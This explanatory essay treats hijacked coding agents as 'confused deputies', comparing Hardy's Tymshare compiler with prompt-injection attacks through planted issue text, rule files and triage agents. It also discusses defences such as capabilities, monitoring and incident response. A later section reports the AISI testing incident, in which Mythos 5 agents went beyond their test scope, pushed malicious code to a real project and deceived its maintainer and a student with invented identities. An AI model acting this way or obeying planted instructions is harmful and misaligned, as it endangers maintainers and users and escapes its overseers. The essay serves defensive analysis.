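A coding agent that follows harmful instructions in a bug report misuses its authority while doing its ordinary job. Other programs did the same long before language models. The term "confused deputy" for such a program dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a mishap about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

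### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write optional debugging output to a file the customer named. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a statistics file in its own system directory. Tymshare therefore gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

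Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to keep them apart. Each part of the story has a counterpart in the attack on Ana's agent at Tidewell:

| Tymshare | Tidewell |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The coding agent |
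| Permission to write in the system directory | Write access, through Ana's login or a workflow token |
| The customer | The stranger who wrote issue 41 |
| The file name he typed | The instructions he planted in the issue |
| The operating system, which checked the compiler's permission | GitHub, which checks the agent's credential |
| The billing file | The login code |

The match is imperfect, because the customer ran the compiler himself, whereas Ana runs the agent that reads the stranger's text. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy broadly, as a program that uses its privilege because of a request from someone who lacks that privilege, which covers both columns of the table. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only when the known user who started the task lacks the permission, as when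 an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salaries.

The two situations need different defences. GitLab's composite identity, which limits an agent to actions that both its own account and its user are allowed to take, would block the salary request if the employee's account had no access to the database. It wouldn't stop the attack through issue 41, because Ana started that task and she is allowed to change the login code.

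### Authority that travels with the request

Tymshare could not easily fix the compiler by adding more rules. Banning access to the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning access to the whole directory would have blocked some legitimate requests. The engineers let the compiler specify whose authority it was using each time it opened a file, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

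Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging output. A customer with no right to change the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, and typing the file's name does not authorise the compiler to write to it. The authority to write therefore comes with the request. According to Hardy, systems built on this principle were usually smaller than conventional ones, because capabilities replaced many separate security mechanisms.

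Tidewell could apply this to its triage agent. When handling a stranger's issue, the agent would have the authority to label and answer that issue but not to change code. GitHub Agentic Workflows comes close to this by limiting the final job to operations that the maintainers declared in advance. Ana could also give her own agent write access to only the booking page, so that it could fix the late bookings but not add a login route.

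She often won't know which files a fix requires, because finding them is part of the work she is delegating. If she grants access to the whole repository to avoid interruptions, a stranger can again misuse the agent's authority. A narrow grant also doesn't control what the agent writes inside the permitted file. The stranger could still persuade the agent to leave out the check that keeps members from reading each other's bookings.

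A more basic difficulty is that a coding agent has no line of code that serves only Ana or only the stranger, because her request and his text enter the same prompt and jointly shape the next action. The programmers of Tymshare's compiler knew whether each file it opened was for the company's statistics or the customer's output, and the compiler only lacked a way to pass that information to the operating system. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the agent's ambiguity as one about what the principal (the person the agent serves) intended, whereas the classic cases were ambiguous about which principal the program was serving. If Ana tells her agent to fix whatever issue 41 describes, the stranger's text is part of what she wants, up to a limit she has not stated.

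The service that receives an agent's request can't determine the limits of the task the user gave the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the caller, but it can't determine that a stranger's message caused the payment.

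*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes making the authority for every step cryptographically traceable to a grant from a human. That would expose an agent that acted without any grant. But the trail for the backdoor from issue 41 would lead to Ana, who did ask the agent to change the code. Lemmer-Webber, who works on capability security, thinks that approach can help with agents "but only so much", because agents mix whatever authority they have.

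### An insider, a thief and a hijacked agent

Companies already have procedures for employees who turn against them and for accounts that somebody has stolen. A hijacked agent can look like either, since the malicious commit comes from a trusted account. But *Delegation Without Trust* lists a manipulated agent and a stolen token as separate threats, and they differ in ways that affect the response:

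| | Malicious insider | Attacker with stolen credentials | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | The owner of the account | The thief | The author of the planted text, but not the agent's owner |
| Cost of gaining trust | Often months of useful work | None, once the thief has a credential | None, if the agent reads text from strangers |
| What monitoring could notice | Work outside the person's usual area | A login or push from an unfamiliar place | An action that doesn't fit the task |
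| Effect of revoking access | Stops the insider, but leaves merged code in place | Stops the thief, if it covers every stolen credential | Stops the agent until someone restores its access |
| Repeatability across projects | Low, because each project must come to trust the person | Limited to projects the credential can reach | High, where projects use similar agents in similar ways |
| Evidence left behind | A long history under one name | Login and push records, often with a foreign address | The planted text and the session log, if both survive |

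The insider column describes someone like Jia Tan, who worked on xz for more than a year before merging a commit alone. An employee who already has access, or who accepts a bribe, would need much less time. An attacker can also get a credential with little effort if malware collects thousands of them at once, as it did before Miasma.

Monitoring for a hijacked agent has to compare its actions with its task, because Ana's agent works on her usual computer, during her usual hours, with her usual login. Its actions are odd only in relation to the task, for example when an agent asked to fix summer bookings edits the login code or contacts an unfamiliar server. A person who knew the task would notice this more easily than a program that only watches logins. But agents also make many harmless detours, such as updating a test in another folder, and if a monitor reports each one, people will soon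 stop reading its reports.

The high repeatability also helps defenders. Projects that use the same agent share its weaknesses, so the vendor can often fix them for every project at once, which is not possible with malicious insiders. GitHub made such a fix when it closed the gap between assigning an issue to Copilot and Copilot reading it.

### When the usual response leaves the cause in place

Suppose Tidewell discovers the extra password in a commit that carries Ana's name and a valid signature. If the club treasurer who oversees the project takes her for a malicious insider, he will dismiss her. Tomasz then takes over her unfinished work and gives issue 41 to the same agent. The issue still contains the planted text, so the agent commits a new backdoor under Tomasz's name.

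Tomasz might instead assume that somebody stole Ana's key. He would revoke it and she would make a new one, which her agent could use the next time it ran. An alert for unfamiliar logins would not have warned them either, because nobody unfamiliar logged in. The attack needed the planted text, an agent that reads and obeys it, and permission to change the code. Revoking the key removes only the permission, and the new key restores it.

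The maintainers should therefore stop the agent before they give anyone a new key. They then need to find and remove the text, and check which other sessions read it. Deleting the issue may not be enough if the agent copied the instructions into AGENTS.md or a memory file. The maintainers also have to review what the agent committed after it read the instructions.

They should still replace the keys, because a hijacked agent may have sent them to the attacker as well as adding the backdoor, and an investigation may not quickly establish whether it did. Cline was right to treat the exposed keys as stolen in February, but it deleted the wrong key.

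Investigators should also not rule out a real insider too quickly. Someone with access could plant the instructions from a second account, let the agent write the backdoor and then claim to be a victim. A log showing that the agent read the instructions would support the claim that they caused the change, but it wouldn't show who wrote them.

### Would each attack have worked without an agent?

Some security engineers may regard hijacked coding agents as an old threat in a new form. This view is easier to assess case by case, by asking what the attacker could still have done without the agent.

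Without Copilot, the hidden instructions in the Trail of Bits issue would have had no effect, because a maintainer who added the translations herself would not have seen them. But the attacker could also have translated the application himself, altered the lock file and opened the pull request from his own fork. The backdoor and its hiding place would have been the same, and a maintainer would still have had to merge the change. Submitting it through the maintainer's own agent probably makes a merge more likely, but Trail of Bits didn't compare the two methods on unsuspecting reviewers.

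The attack route that Khan demonstrated against Cline depended on the triage agent, which could run a stranger's code in response to an issue title. An ordinary script that sorted issues by keyword would have treated the malicious title as text and installed nothing. The later steps of the route required no language model, and the TanStack attackers poisoned a release cache without hijacking an agent. It is unproven whether the person who released cline 2.3.0 also needed the agent.

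The Miasma worm barely relied on a model. It pushed its commits with stolen credentials, and only its Cursor rule required an agent to follow an instruction. Without coding agents, the worm would have had fewer chances to run, but it could still have started through VS Code or a project's test command.

The claim is mostly right about Miasma and wrong about the first step of Clinejection. Whether it holds for the Trail of Bits attack depends on how much less carefully maintainers read code they asked for. Hardy's paper supports a broader version of the claim, since Cline's triage agent was a confused deputy and that problem was about half a century old. But Tymshare could change how its compiler opened files, whereas Cline had no comparable way to make a model read strangers' issues without following instructions in them.

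### Malicious code that no outsider requested

All these attacks began with an outsider who wrote the instructions or the malware. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents could act against real projects without an outsider's involvement. Because these agents were not hijacked, they belong in a fourth category, alongside insiders, account thieves and hijacked agents.

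AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

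In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, much as somebody had pressed Lasse Collin to share control of xz. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer about the code. Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an agent, and its replies made him doubt his finding until he tested the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

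Nobody had told the agent to attack the project or deceive anyone. AISI thinks the agent was trying to complete its assigned challenge. In some runs, an error in the prompt had led it to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and had not previously thought that models with alignment training (training to act as their developers and users intend) needed this instruction.

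The agent may have believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation, but in August AISI could not say whether it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the evaluation without giving the model access to real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore seems to explain only part of its behaviour.

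*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* also includes a test of 100 simulated scenarios, each with a challenge for the model to solve and outsiders it could attack. It reports similar problems in models from several companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst case. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent applies only once an agent has reached that point, so it gives little indication of how often a new run would get there.

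Maintainers can respond to such a pull request as they would to any other, since malicious code is equally dangerous no matter who wanted it. The people who run the agent need different safeguards. Limiting the agent's network access and credentials would have helped AISI, but removing strangers' text from its prompt would not, because no stranger had planted the goal. AISI is now restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

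The fourth category can also lead to a hijack. According to AISI, the agent tried to plant instructions where other people's AI systems might follow them. If a coding agent with write access had followed them, an outside agent would have hijacked it.

These results come from unusual tests, in which safeguards were off and the security challenges were difficult. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The results do not show that an ordinary coding agent will start to attack other projects, but companies still have a reason to limit what an agent could reach if it did.

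### Who answers for the commit?

The person who planted the instructions bears most of the blame for a hijacked agent's commit, but projects often can't identify them. Someone else then has to explain the commit, repair the damage and change whatever made the attack possible. Legal liability is separate and depends on contracts and national law.

Ana is the natural person to explain the change, because she chose the task and can find out what her agent read. GitHub and GitLab already give her part of this role when they name her on the work she assigns to their hosted agents. Blaming her for instructions that GitHub's page did not show her would be harsher. If Tidewell punished every such mistake, she would also have a reason to keep quiet about the next one, when the maintainers most need to know which text the agent read.

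Tomasz is responsible for missing what a careful reviewer could have seen. He should have asked why a booking fix added a login route, but it is less reasonable to expect him to notice one wrong address in a lock file.

Vendors have often assigned responsibility to their users, as Cursor did for malicious rule files. This is fair where users can see the danger and have a practical way to avoid it. It is much less fair for a flaw inside the product, such as the permission check in Claude Code Action that accepted every bot. A project that kept the default setting could reasonably believe strangers couldn't start its agent.

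The project is responsible for the authority it gives the agent. Hardy traced the fault to the extra permission, not to the code that wrote the debugging output. By the same reasoning, much of the responsibility at Cline lies with the decisions to let any GitHub user start the triage agent, to give it a shell, and to use nightly keys that also worked for production.

In the AISI case, the person who set the task had not asked for the malicious code, and no outsider was to blame. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it informed GitHub and the people affected. Anthropic is responsible for how it trained the model. The maintainer had not agreed to any of this, but he and a student had to stop the code.

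Another problem is that when an agent starts automatically, nobody may have asked for the particular change. GitHub attributes such a pull request to the automation's creator, while GitLab uses a service account. GitHub's practice is better here because the creator, unlike a service account, can explain the automation's permissions to Tomasz and turn it off.
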